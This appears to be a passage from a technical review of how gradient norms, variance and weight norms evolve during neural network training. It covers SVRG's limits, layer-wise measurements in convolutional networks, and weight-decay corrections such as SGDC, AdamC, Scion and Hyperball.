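SVRG reduced the variance by a factor of two to four early in training for a LeNet, an early convolutional network with about 62,000 weights. For a ResNet-110 and a DenseNet (a network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers), it raised the variance for most of each epoch until the first learning-rate cut at epoch 150. The reduction was only twofold 2 per cent of the way through an epoch, about eight steps after the snapshot. After 11 per cent, SVRG had a higher variance than SGD. Later in the epoch, its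 variance was about twice that of SGD, as expected from the formula when the old and new gradients are uncorrelated.

Defazio and Bottou considered whether the snapshot went out of date so quickly because the weights moved further or because the gradient changed more per unit of distance. At epoch 50, the DenseNet moved away from its snapshot much faster than the LeNet, but the gradient change per unit of distance was similar for both networks. They concluded that the faster movement was the main cause.

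SVRG's failure is indirect evidence that the weights were not settling at a point. If they had been, the snapshot would have stayed close to them and SVRG would have cancelled nearly all the noise. The failure shows that the weights moved far enough within an epoch to change the individual gradients substantially. It does not show whether the ordinary gradient variance was rising, because SVRG can fail at any level of noise.

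SVRG also failed to speed up training on ImageNet. A ResNet-18 made slightly slower progress per epoch with SVRG than with SGD, even without counting SVRG's extra computation. Since the CIFAR-10 results suggested that SVRG might help late in training, Defazio and Bottou tried switching it on at epoch 20, 40, 60 or 80 of ResNet-50 runs, but test accuracy did not improve in any of them.

Faghri and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2020. SVRG lost its advantage in their random-features models with many features per example, and they suggested that little noise was left to remove. That may be true of those models, but it does not explain the ResNet-110 and DenseNet results, where SVRG added noise. On MNIST, where the loss came close to zero, SVRG worked particularly well late in training.

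*Variance Reduction in Deep Learning* (Tondji, Kashubin and Cisse, 2021) attributes the earlier failures to factors such as data augmentation and dropout. It combines clusters of similar training examples with several momentum terms, and reports faster convergence than standard optimisers on CIFAR and ImageNet. The method differs considerably from SVRG, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that old snapshots quickly become less useful.

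Yin and colleagues kept the snapshot but multiplied its correction by a coefficient α. The best α is the covariance of the current and old gradients divided by the variance of the old one. With this choice, the variance is 1 − ρ² times its original value, so the correction never increases it. The table assumes that both gradients have the same variance.

| Correlation ρ | Variance with standard SVRG, relative to SGD | Variance with the best α, relative to SGD |
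|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

They measured the best coefficient in small networks on CIFAR-10. It stayed near 1 for a single trained layer, but fell to about 0.6 with two layers and 0.4 with four. In the deeper networks, it also declined during training, mainly because the old and new gradients became less correlated. Finding the exact coefficient takes too much computation in large networks, so they start it between 0.5 and 1 and lower it steadily to zero.

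With this schedule, ConvNeXt-Femto, a small convolutional network, had lower gradient variance than with AdamW alone for the first ten epochs on CIFAR-10, and about the same variance after that. On ImageNet, the modified method reduced the final training loss in all six networks tested, but often only slightly. For the largest ConvNeXt, the loss fell from 2.644 to 2.642, while validation accuracy fell from 83.7 to 83.1 per cent. ConvNeXt-Femto's loss fell more, from 3.487 to 3.467, but its run with the modified method also used twice the learning rate.

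The modified method needs large batches. On STL-10, another image dataset, it did worse than AdamW when the batches were small, possibly because noisier minibatch gradients are less correlated with their old values. Although a coefficient can prevent the old gradient from doing harm, SVRG still cannot remove most of the noise without that correlation.

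## Measurements layer by layer in convolutional networks

In small image classifiers that Yun studied in 2025, the gradient of the whole network shrank steadily while the gradients of some layers grew. Defazio found much closer agreement between the layers of a ResNet-50, but measured the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm, which can stay the same whether the gradients grow or shrink.

### Spread of entries in three networks

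Yun trained ResNet-20, ResNet-56 and VGG-16-BN (a VGG with batch normalisation) on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, and tracked the standard deviation of the gradient entries in each layer and across the whole network. The whole-network figure includes only gradient tensors with at least two dimensions, so it excludes biases and the normalisation layers' weights.

The standard deviation fell in some layers and rose or fluctuated in others, in a pattern that depended on the architecture. The global standard deviation declined in all three networks.

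Layers with many weights dominate the global standard deviation of the gradient entries. If the entries average close to zero, the square of the global standard deviation is the mean of the layers' squared standard deviations, weighted by the number of weights in each layer. In the standard ResNet-20, the last of its three stages holds about three quarters of the weights, while the first convolution has only 432 out of roughly 270,000. If every layer started with the same standard deviation, doubling the first convolution's would raise the global standard deviation by 0.24 per cent.

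Gradient norms can change in opposite directions in different layers. Suppose a two-layer network has 1,000 weights in layer A and 100,000 in layer B, and that between two checkpoints the gradient norm of A doubles while that of B halves.

| | Norm before | Norm after | Spread of entries before | Spread of entries after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0095 | 0.0190 |
| Layer B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0063 | 0.0032 |
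| Whole network | 2.02 | 1.17 | 0.0064 | 0.0037 |

The global norm falls by 42 per cent, although the typical gradient entry in layer A is now six times as large as in layer B. If the gradient in A doubles and the gradient in B halves again, the global norm rises to 1.3, so the decline need not last.

### Does the decline contradict rising variance?

Faghri and colleagues found that gradient variance across minibatches rose during training on CIFAR-10. Yun's result need not conflict with theirs, because the spread of entries within one gradient reveals little about how that gradient would change with a different sample of images. *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) criticises earlier research on gradient noise for a similar confusion, because that research studied the stochastic gradient at one iteration instead of its difference from the full-batch gradient.

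The two quantities are still connected, since the mean squared minibatch norm is ‖G‖² + V/B. If ‖G‖² falls from 4 to 1 while V/B rises from 1 to 2, the total falls from 5 to 3, and the squared spread of entries falls in the same proportion. But if V/B already makes up nearly all of the total, the spread can fall substantially only if V falls. In that case the two studies' results for the variance itself would conflict, which is possible because their networks and optimisers differ.

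Growing weights may be another cause of the decline. Yun's runs used AdamW with batches of 256, a weight decay of 0.00005 and a learning rate that started at 0.001 and fell by a quarter every 30 epochs. At these settings, weight decay removes only about 0.1 per cent of the weights' length over 300 epochs. The normalised layers therefore train almost as if there were no weight decay, so their weights tend to grow and their gradients to shrink, even if the loss gets no flatter.

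We can roughly estimate the possible size of this effect by assuming that successive gradients are uncorrelated. Each AdamW step then adds about η² to the mean square of a layer's weights, which totals 0.013 over the whole run. The table assumes standard random initialisation, in which layers with more input channels start with smaller weights.

| Layer with 3 × 3 filters | Typical weight at start | Typical weight at end | Resulting fall in gradient |
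|---|---|---|---|
| 16 input channels (early ResNet-20) | 0.118 | 0.165 | 1.4 times |
| 64 input channels (late ResNet-20) | 0.059 | 0.130 | 2.2 times |
| 512 input channels (late VGG-16) | 0.021 | 0.118 | 5.6 times |

Weight growth could explain part of the global decline and some of the differences between layers. It cannot explain why the gradient grew in a normalised layer whose weights also grew, because the gradient at unit weight norm must have increased there by a larger factor than the weight norm. Plotting weight norms would separate the two effects, but Yun did not plot them.

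### A scaling method built on the trend

Yun used the global decline to design a method called Gradient Autoscaled Normalization. An older method, Z-score normalisation, divides each layer's gradient by its own standard deviation. A layer with a standard deviation of 0.00001 then has its gradient multiplied by 100,000, which Yun blames for poor results or divergence, especially in VGG networks. The new method subtracts the mean from each layer's gradient and then multiplies every layer by the same number,

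a = (4/|log s|)ᵖ,

where s is the global standard deviation. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The first step uses p = 2. If that gives a multiplier below 0.5, later steps use p = 1, so that a small initial gradient does not make the updates too small. Otherwise p stays at 2.

For example, with natural logarithms and s = 0.001, the first multiplier is 0.34, so the method switches to p = 1, which raises the multiplier to 0.58. If s later falls to 0.0001, the multiplier falls to 0.43, so the tenfold decline in the original gradient becomes a 13-fold decline after scaling.

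Yun then trained the same three architectures for 200 epochs on CIFAR-100, with label smoothing and CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | ResNet-20 | ResNet-56 | VGG-16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW alone | 59.32 | 70.01 | 74.54 |
| With gradient normalisation | 59.58 | 70.50 | 74.18 |
| With gradient centralisation | 60.72 | 69.73 | 73.82 |
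| With Z-score normalisation | 59.53 | 68.58 | 73.91 |
| With Yun's method | 61.34 | 71.29 | 74.54 |

The method gained 2.0 points on ResNet-20 and 1.3 on ResNet-56, and made no difference on VGG-16-BN. Yun lists only one accuracy for each combination, with no spread across random seeds, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller differences is due to chance.

The scaling is also unlikely to have caused the gains, because AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which almost cancels out a multiplier that changes slowly. Subtracting the mean does change AdamW's steps. Gradient centralisation, which also subtracts means, gave the largest gain among the alternatives on ResNet-20 but lowered accuracy on ResNet-56. Repeating the comparison with plain SGD, where the multiplier directly changes the step, would test the idea better.

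Yun's convergence theorem covers plain SGD, but it is the classical bound with ηa in place of η. The proof treats the multiplier a as constant over the run and leaves out mean subtraction. Yun also says that a never exceeds 1, but the formula gives values above 1 when s is between about 0.018 and 55.

### Gradient-to-weight ratios in a ResNet-50

Defazio trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 100 epochs and plotted the gradient-to-weight ratio of each normalised layer, after smoothing the gradient norms. One run used SGD with a constant learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0001 and no momentum. For these settings, the predicted ratio at which weight decay balances the gradient steps is about 0.045 for every normalised layer.

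The layers started with different ratios but quickly converged to the predicted value and stayed there. The predicted adjustment time of 25,000 steps, or about five epochs with batches of 256, also roughly matches how long they took to converge.

Layers with the same ratio can have different gradients. At this ratio, a layer with a weight norm of 10 has a gradient norm of 0.45, and one with a weight norm of 2 has a gradient norm of 0.09. Both norms can also change while the ratio stays constant. If a layer's weight norm rises by 10 per cent, its gradient norm must also rise by 10 per cent. The gradient at unit weight norm, which is the product of the two norms, then rises by 21 per cent. At a constant learning rate in equilibrium, a layer's gradient can therefore grow only if the loss has become steeper or noisier for that layer.

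Defazio's other run used momentum of 0.9 and a cosine schedule with a warm-up. The ratios approached the predicted value early, followed it closely through most of training, and climbed rapidly at the end. The table shows that by then the weights adjust too slowly to keep up. The table leaves out the warm-up and assumes 5,000 steps per epoch. Its last column gives the time in which a small deviation shrinks by a factor of e if the learning rate stays fixed.

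| Epoch | Learning rate | Predicted ratio | Epochs needed to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 1 |
| 90 | 0.0024 | 0.090 | 20 |
| 99 | 0.000025 | 0.90 | 2,000 |

At epoch 90, the weights would need about 20 epochs to adjust, but only 10 remain.

These measurements help explain why Yun's results differed between layers. Yun compared absolute gradient sizes in runs with almost no weight decay, where only the growth of the layers' weights pulls them towards a common ratio over the length of the run.

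### Alignment without weight decay

Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2024), in *On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks*, prove that the gradient-to-weight ratios of any two normalised layers approach each other at any constant learning rate η. This happens because layers with larger gradients grow larger weights. The proof assumes no weight decay and that each layer's gradient norm at unit weight norm, c, stays constant. After many steps t, ‖w‖² is about ηc√(2t). The gradient-to-weight ratio is c/‖w‖², so it tends to 1/(η√(2t)), which does not depend on c.

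The learning rate determines how quickly this happens. Suppose two layers each have a weight norm of 1, and their unit gradients are 1 and 100. The table shows their ratios after one step.

| Learning rate | Ratio, small-gradient layer | Ratio, large-gradient layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

A learning rate of 0.1 equalises the layers immediately. Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand call this the critical learning rate, and it equals one over the geometric mean of the two initial ratios. A rate of 1 overshoots, so the layer that was learning a hundred times faster than the other now learns fifty times more slowly. At the critical rate, the larger gradient falls from 100 to about 10 in a single step, only because the layer's weights have grown tenfold.

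The doctoral thesis *On the Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Mehmeti-Göpel, 2024) describes a 110-layer convolutional network without residual connections in which the initial differences were so large that it failed to train at any constant learning rate. The thesis also notes that, unlike in the model, gradients in real training get smaller as the network learns, even after removing the effect of weight growth. This supports the classical expectation better than a falling raw gradient does, because larger weights cannot produce it.

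### Gradient directions from step to step

Researchers use cosine similarity to measure whether successive gradients point the same way, which the gradient norm does not show. The cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

*Layer-Dependent Structure in Gradient Noise of Small Convolutional Networks*, an exploratory study from 2026, examines whether gradient patterns repeat when training starts from different random weights. It tracks the norms, directions and correlations of each layer's gradients over several seeds on standard vision datasets. Early layers consistently had better-aligned gradient updates than deeper layers, which varied more. This ordering held across the study's architectures, datasets and optimisation settings, but the abstract gives no effect sizes.

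If alignment means the similarity of two minibatch gradients at the same weights, it is closely related to the noise scale. The cosine between the two gradients is then roughly ‖G‖²/(‖G‖² + V/B), where the cosine, ‖G‖² and V are all computed for one layer. For a batch of 128, a noise scale of 128 gives an average cosine of 0.5, and a noise scale of 2,000 gives 0.06. Better alignment in early layers would therefore mean less noise relative to the signal, but not necessarily less noise in absolute terms.

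Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2022) found a different pattern in an earlier experiment with larger networks. In *Understanding Stochastic Optimization Behavior at the Layer Update Level*, they trained ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 three times each on CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 and a constant learning rate of 0.05. They compared each layer's gradient with its gradient at the previous step and called an update non-random if the absolute value of the cosine between the two exceeded √(ln n/n), where n is the number of weights in the layer. Without momentum, updates were clearly non-random only in layers close to the output or to residual connections.

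The threshold is lower for larger layers, at 0.066 for a layer with 1,728 weights and 0.0025 for one with 2.4 million. The large layers near the end of a ResNet can therefore pass with a much lower cosine, which may explain some of the difference from the 2026 study. A layer with a cosine near zero may still be learning, since a small but consistent signal can add up over thousands of steps.

Morchdi, Zhou and colleagues, in *Exploring Gradient Oscillation in Deep Neural Network Training*, used full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise and takes one step per epoch. At a learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, every network went through a long period in which successive gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions.

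| Network | Epochs in run | Gradients mostly agree | Gradients mostly oscillate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple convolutional network | 1,500 | First 10 epochs | After epoch 10 |
| VGG-16 | 1,500 | Most of the first 500 epochs | After epoch 500 |
| ResNet-18 | 500 | After epoch 150 | First 120 epochs |

The loss fell mostly during oscillation, and all layers followed the same pattern. At a learning rate of 0.001, however, the layers behaved differently. In the ResNet-18, the gradient of the first layer oscillated for most of the run, while successive gradients of the last layer were almost parallel. The simple network showed a similar but weaker contrast.

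The global cosine hid this difference because the first layer's gradients were much larger. For example, if the first layer has a gradient norm of 1 and a cosine of −0.9, and the last has a norm of 0.1 and a cosine of 0.95, the cosine for both layers combined is −0.88. Oscillation also inflates the norm. Two gradients of length 1 with a cosine of −0.9 average to a vector of length 0.22, so most of the first layer's gradient would cancel out. Morchdi and colleagues suggest that the loss curves more sharply along the input layers' weights, which would lower the largest stable step size for those layers.

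### How much each layer moves and contributes

Differences in direction could also explain why layers that take equally large steps travel different distances. *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change* (Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues, 2020) trained ResNet-18, VGG-19 and AlexNet (an early, shallower convolutional network) on four small image datasets, using a constant learning rate, 150 epochs and five seeds. For each layer, it divided the sum of the absolute weight changes over an epoch by the sum of the absolute weights.

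Early layers generally changed less than later ones. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the change increased from the first block of layers to the third and was similar in the third and fourth. The fourth block changed most on CIFAR-100, but less than the third on MNIST, which is much easier. In VGG-19, the last layers changed least.

Agrawal and colleagues treat a small relative change as a sign that a layer is approaching its optimum. But in a normalised layer at equilibrium, the relative size of each step does not depend on how near the layer is to an optimum. With the settings for ResNet-18 (a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0001), uncorrelated steps would move every normalised layer by about 28 per cent of its weight norm over an epoch of 390 steps. Early layers would move less if their steps partly cancelled, which could be tested by comparing the change per step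 with the change per epoch.

A layer can also move a long way without reducing the loss. *LCA Loss Change Allocation for Neural Network Training* (2019) divides the change in the loss among the weights according to each weight's movement and gradient. Only slightly more than half of the weights helped to reduce the loss at any given step, and some entire layers moved, on average, in a direction that raised it. The study attributes this to a slight lag behind the other layers. Even so, small bursts of learning often occurred in all layers at the same step. A layer with a large gradient may therefore contribute little to the fall in the loss, or even slow it.

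### Small networks and short runs

The global gradient does not shrink in all convolutional networks as it did in Yun's measurements. Its norm rose when Defazio trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Yun acknowledges observing only convolutional networks, and expects vision transformers to behave differently. Defazio says many standard test problems cannot show the rise in gradient norm at the end of training, because their networks lack normalised layers, train too briefly or overfit badly.

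Accumulated weight decay is a better measure than the number of epochs of whether a run is long enough for its normalised layers to reach equilibrium. It is the sum of ηλ over all steps, divided by 1 − β for SGD with momentum. If it is well below 1, layers can keep the differences they started with. The table assumes batch sizes of 128 for Agrawal and colleagues and 256 for Defazio.

| Run | Epochs | Accumulated weight decay |
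|---|---|---|
| Yun, CIFAR-10 | 300 | 0.001 |
| Agrawal and colleagues, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 150 | 5.9 |
| Defazio, constant rate, ImageNet | 100 | 5 |
| Defazio, cosine schedule, ImageNet | 100 | 25 |

Yun's run has the most epochs but by far the least accumulated decay. Even if the learning rate stayed at its initial value, the accumulated decay would take about 100,000 epochs to reach 1. With the settings Agrawal and colleagues used, small networks can reach equilibrium in a run of practical length, so weight decay and learning rate may matter more than network size.

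Evidence from other architectures is mixed. In transformers, *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) found the layers consistent enough to estimate the whole network's noise scale from its normalisation layers alone. But in large image generators trained with Adam, *Analyzing and Improving the Training Dynamics of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that weights kept growing and the relative size of the updates drifted unequally between layers, so larger networks and longer runs do not by themselves make the layers behave alike.

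## Experiments that change the schedule, the weight decay or the weight norm

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, lowering the weight decay along with the learning rate removes the jump in gradient norm at the end of the run. A slower rise over the whole run remains unexplained. In language models, similar changes often produce both a flatter gradient norm and a better model, but some produce only one of the two. The effective learning rate explains these results better than the size of the gradient does.

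### Correcting the weight decay

In a normalised layer at equilibrium, the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm is √(2λ/η), so it rises as the learning rate η falls. In 2025, Defazio proposed lowering the weight decay λ at the same time, by replacing it with

λη/ηₘₐₓ,

where ηₘₐₓ is the highest learning rate in the schedule. The equilibrium ratio becomes

√(2(λη/ηₘₐₓ)/η) = √(2λ/ηₘₐₓ),

because the current learning rate cancels. At each step, the weights shrink by a fraction λη²/ηₘₐₓ instead of λη. Defazio calls the corrected optimisers SGDC and AdamC, and applies the correction only to normalised layers.

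Making weight decay independent of the learning rate does not solve the problem. If the weights shrink by a fixed fraction κ at every step, the equilibrium ratio is √(2κ)/η, which is even more sensitive to the learning rate. The table compares the three rules for λ = 0.0001, ηₘₐₓ = 0.1 and κ = 0.00001, without momentum.

| Learning rate | Ratio, ordinary decay | Ratio, fixed fraction | Ratio, corrected decay |
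|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| 0.001 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0.045 |

The correction also changes how fast the layer learns. With corrected decay the weight norm stays constant, so cutting the learning rate a hundredfold makes the weights rotate a hundred times more slowly, compared with ten times in the long run under ordinary decay. Switching on the correction therefore changes both the gradient size and the effective learning rate, and either could explain a lower loss.

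Xie, Xu and colleagues had already linked weight decay to large gradients in 2023, in *On the Overlooked Pitfalls of Weight Decay and How to Mitigate Them*. According to Defazio, they proved a bound on the convergence rate that depends on the weight decay, and proposed a weight decay schedule to compensate. Defazio objects that the bound gives no concrete reason for gradients to grow over time. The equilibrium calculation gives a reason and predicts how much they grow.

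### The test on a ResNet-50

Defazio compared SGD and SGDC on ImageNet, using momentum, a cosine schedule and batches of 256. For each method, Defazio tried learning rates from 0.01 to 1 and weight decays from 0.00005 to 0.01, then plotted the average of five runs with different random seeds.

With SGDC, the gradient norm no longer rose rapidly at the end of training, but it still rose slowly and roughly linearly over the whole run. Defazio also reports that SGDC improved on ordinary SGD.

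This is stronger evidence about cause than the earlier gradient curves, because the experiment changed the suspected mechanism. However, Defazio tuned the two methods separately, so their best learning rates and weight decays may have differed, and less weight decay would by itself make the rise smaller. Comparing the methods at identical peak settings would rule out this explanation. Still, the correction has little effect while the learning rate is near its maximum, and the part of the rise it removed was at the end of training, as the theory predicts.

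### Weight decay and schedules in language models

Defazio ran the same comparison on a language model with 120 million weights, trained on 200 billion tokens with a cosine schedule and a weight decay of 0.05. With AdamW, the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end of training while the weight norm fell rapidly. AdamC removed most of the rise, kept the weight norm much steadier and gave a notably lower loss.

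The run had to be long because weights shrink slowly. At the lowest peak learning rate Defazio tried, 0.001, weight decay accumulates to about 3.5 over the second half of the run. In a 10-billion-token run with the same settings, it would accumulate to about 0.17, enough to shrink the weights by at most 16 per cent.

Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, varied the weight decay, the schedule and the peak learning rate separately. They trained a model with 124 million weights on up to 16.8 billion tokens (128,000 steps) and recorded the gradient norm before clipping. The schedules were cosine, linear and warmup-stable-decay (WSD), which holds the learning rate constant after the warm-up and lowers it only in the last fifth of the run. The table shows their results for AdamW.

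| Change | Gradient norm late in training | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0 instead of 0.1 | Smaller and flatter | Higher |
| Weight decay 0.5 instead of 0.1, shorter runs | Larger | Lower |
| Weight decay 0.5 instead of 0.1, longest run | Much larger | Higher |
| WSD instead of cosine | Smaller and flatter | Slightly higher |

The gradient norms mostly follow the theory of weight decay. Without decay, the weights keep growing, which makes the gradients smaller. The theory also explains the difference between the schedules. If the cosine schedule peaks at 0.001 and the weight decay is 0.1, the accumulated decay over the second half of the run is about 1.2, so the weights have time to shrink as the learning rate falls. The WSD runs used half the peak learning rate, and the accumulated decay during their final fifth is only about 0.43. This decay can shrink the weights by at most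 35 per cent, and so increase the gradients of scale-invariant layers by at most half.

Lower peak learning rates also gave larger gradients for most optimisers, as they did in the constant-rate ResNet-101 runs on ImageNet. The exceptions were Lion and Signum, which use only the sign of each entry in a running average of gradients. Their gradient norm rose and then fell, with a pronounced drop when the WSD schedule lowered the learning rate. Shrinking weights cannot explain this drop. Semenov and colleagues connect the unusual rise and fall to a learning rate close to the value at which these optimisers diverge. If the weights were bouncing across steep directions of the loss, a smaller step would reduce both the bouncing and the gradient, but the benchmark did not measure whether they were.

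In these experiments, a flat gradient-norm curve was a poor guide to choosing the weight decay. Removing weight decay gave the flattest curve but a worse model, and the gap in loss widened as the runs got longer. In shorter runs, a decay of 0.5 gave both the steepest late rise in gradient norm and the lowest loss.

### A rival derivation of the same correction

In December 2025, Chou derived the same dependence on the learning rate from a different assumption, that updates become uncorrelated with the weights once the weight norm has settled. Without momentum, the squared weight norm then settles at about

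ηC/(2λ),

where C is the mean squared length of the update before multiplication by the learning rate. Making λ proportional to η again removes the learning rate from the result. The derivation does not require a normalisation layer, and it applies to any optimiser whose updates keep a steady average size.

Chou illustrated this by simulating a vector of 1,000 numbers that receives random noise and weight decay at every step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the predicted squared length is 1,000 × 0.001/2 = 0.5, which gives a length of 0.71. At a constant learning rate the simulated vector settled near its predicted length, and with a cosine schedule it shrank towards the end, as the weights of real networks do. The simulation has no loss, and therefore no loss gradient, so it explains only why the weights shrink. The growth in the gradient still depends on the layer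 being at least approximately scale-invariant.

Defazio's derivation leaves the output layer uncorrected because no normalisation follows it, and Chou's does so because the layer's updates stay correlated with its weights. Once a network classifies an example correctly, multiplying all its scores by a number slightly above 1 lowers the cross-entropy, so gradient steps keep increasing the norm of the output weights.

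The two corrections also differ on momentum when the optimiser rescales every update to a fixed size. Chou used Scion, which does this, and defined α as the share of the newest gradient in its running average. When α is small, successive updates average mostly the same gradients, and the weight norm grows larger. Chou's correction therefore multiplies the weight decay by (2 − α)/α as well as by the learning rate. If α is constant, the two corrections differ only by a constant factor.

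To separate them, Chou trained a vision transformer on ImageNet for 90 epochs while raising α from 0.01 to 1, which reduces the factor from 199 to 1. The weight and gradient norms swung widely when the weight decay followed only the learning rate, but stayed steady when it also followed α. This supports Chou's formula for optimisers like Scion. However, the run with unstable norms reached a higher final accuracy. Chou suggests that its smaller weights may have compensated for an effective learning rate that had fallen too low.

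In more typical runs, the correction made the norms steadier but had little effect on performance. A language model with 124 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, reached a final loss of 2.838 with corrected Scion and 2.846 with ordinary Scion. Chou doesn't report how much the loss varied across seeds. The table shows the vision transformer's mean accuracy over three seeds, in per cent, with the standard deviation.

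| Optimiser | 90 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 76.92 ± 0.13 | 79.73 ± 0.12 |
| AdamC | 76.98 ± 0.10 | 79.70 ± 0.08 |
| Scion | 78.68 ± 0.09 | 80.10 ± 0.14 |
| Corrected Scion | 78.53 ± 0.10 | 79.94 ± 0.08 |

AdamC's steadier gradients brought no measurable gain here. The runs may have been too short for a fair test, since the weight norm under AdamC had apparently not settled after 300 epochs. Corrected Scion reached a steady state but scored slightly below ordinary Scion. When Chou let corrected Scion's target weight norm fall during training, the difference nearly vanished, and accuracy was 80.06 per cent after 300 epochs.

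### Gradient size or effective learning rate?

Under plain SGD, the size of a scale-invariant layer's gradient does not by itself affect what the network learns, because rescaling the weights and adjusting the learning rate to match changes the gradient but leaves the learned function the same. Keeping the gradient size more constant during training can therefore help only through something else that changes with it, and the obvious candidate is the effective learning rate.

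Schedule-Free training is a useful test because its learning rate does not fall. It keeps a running average of the weights the optimiser has visited and uses that average as the final model. It computes each gradient close to the average, typically at a mixture of 90 per cent average and 10 per cent current weights. In *ScheduleFree+*, Defazio (2026) found that the gradient norm still more than doubled during training with a weight decay of 0.05.

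The averaging explains the rise. Weight decay keeps the optimiser's weights at a roughly fixed length, like points on a sphere, but the average of different points on a sphere lies inside it. For example, two perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 have an average of length 0.71. In these runs, the norm of the average fell by about half before it stabilised. So gradients can grow without a fall in the learning rate if something else shortens the weights used to compute them.

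Reducing the weight decay to 0.002 let the weights grow, which flattened the gradient curve and lowered the loss considerably. That result alone would suggest that flat gradients are better. Defazio then restored the larger weight decay and divided the step size by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, smoothed over recent steps. Adam's steps rotate a shorter weight vector by a larger angle, and shorter weight vectors also have larger gradients, so reducing the step size as the gradient grows limits the rotation.

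| Schedule-Free run | Gradient norm | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.05 | More than doubles | Clearly higher |
| Weight decay 0.002 | Flatter | Low |
| Larger weight decay, adjusted step size | Rises higher than with the small decay, then stabilises | Same as with the small decay |

The last two runs had very different gradient norms but the same final loss. This suggests that the first run did worse because its effective learning rate kept rising, and that the small weight decay helped by preventing that rise.

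If the weight decay is multiplied by an adaptive step size, a change in the step size moves the equilibrium ratio, which changes the gradient norm, which changes the step size again. To break this loop, Defazio sets the decay at each step to η²λ, without dividing by a maximum learning rate, so the equilibrium ratio is √(2λ). Defazio believes this loop is the main reason many earlier methods for setting learning rates automatically failed, but the experiments do not test those methods one by one.

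Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, remove the equilibrium altogether. Their method, Hyperball, starts from the update u that another optimiser proposes, rescales it to a fixed length and then rescales the resulting weights to their initial norm R:

w′ = R × unit(w − ηR × unit(u)),

where unit(·) divides a vector by its length. The learning rate η then almost exactly sets the angle of each step. At η = 0.01, for example, the weights turn by about 0.01 radians, or 0.57 degrees, whatever the size of the gradient. They apply this to the main weight matrices of a transformer and leave the remaining weights to Adam.

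Hyperball improved on weight decay in several comparisons. On a public benchmark with a small language model, Adam with Hyperball reached a loss of 3.2741 in 4,875 steps, while AdamW reached 3.2790 in 5,625. The gain was smaller for Muon, an optimiser that gives the main directions of each matrix update equal strength. After 3,325 steps, Muon's loss was 3.2782 with Hyperball and 3.2790 with weight decay. In models with 1.2 billion weights, AdamW needed 20 to 30 per cent more tokens to match Muon with Hyperball, but only about 10 per cent more to match Muon with weight decay.

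These gains do not show that steadier gradients help, because Hyperball fixes the length of the updates as well as the norm of the weights. The paper's main text also plots gradient norms only for an ordinary AdamW run, where the gradients of the attention matrices rose late in training as the weights in those matrices shrank.

In another experiment from the same study, Wen and colleagues trained two models with AdamW, one with a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.2, the other with 0.004 and 0.1. The product of learning rate and weight decay is the same in both runs, so the weights should rotate at the same rate, but the equilibrium weight norm √(ηn/(2λ)) is twice as large in the second. The two weight matrices they checked, both in one layer, did have about twice the norm in the second run. If those matrices are close to scale-invariant, their gradients were about half as large,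 yet the training losses of the two runs were nearly identical.

A third comparison helps explain why removing weight decay made models worse in the 2025 benchmark despite their smaller gradients. Wen and colleagues trained with and without weight decay on the same learning-rate schedule. Without decay, the weights grew and each step changed their direction less and less. The loss with decay was higher than without it at first, but lower by the end. They interpret this as decay speeding up progress along flat directions of the loss, while larger oscillations in steep directions hide that progress until the learning rate falls.

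A gradient curve can therefore be flat whether the effective learning rate suits the model or is too low. A flat curve may still be useful, because a run is easier to control when the gradient and weight norms are both steady, even if the final loss is the same. Defazio found that the small weight decay behind the flat Schedule-Free curve caused rapid weight growth, unpredictable behaviour in larger models and problems storing weights at low precision.

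### What remains open for convolutional networks

Only the ResNet-50 comparison used a convolutional network. Chou's ImageNet runs used a transformer, and the Schedule-Free and Hyperball experiments used language models. Transformers are only approximately scale-invariant, so they are a weaker test of the equilibrium theory than a ResNet.

There is good evidence that weight decay and the falling learning rate jointly cause the late jump in a ResNet-50. This mechanism cannot explain why the gradient did not shrink in the ResNet-101 runs at constant learning rates. It also has little bearing on Yun's small CIFAR-10 networks, which trained with so little weight decay that correcting it would change almost nothing.

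The slow rise that remained under SGDC must have another cause. If it comes from normalised layers at a constant gradient-to-weight ratio, the gradient at unit weight norm, ‖ĝ‖, must be growing even faster. For example, if a layer's gradient rises by 20 per cent, its weight norm does too, so ‖ĝ‖ must rise by 44 per cent. Weight decay would be letting the weights grow, which would offset part of the rise in ‖ĝ‖. The rise could also come from the output layer or from the normalisation layers' own weights, which the equilibrium does not cover.

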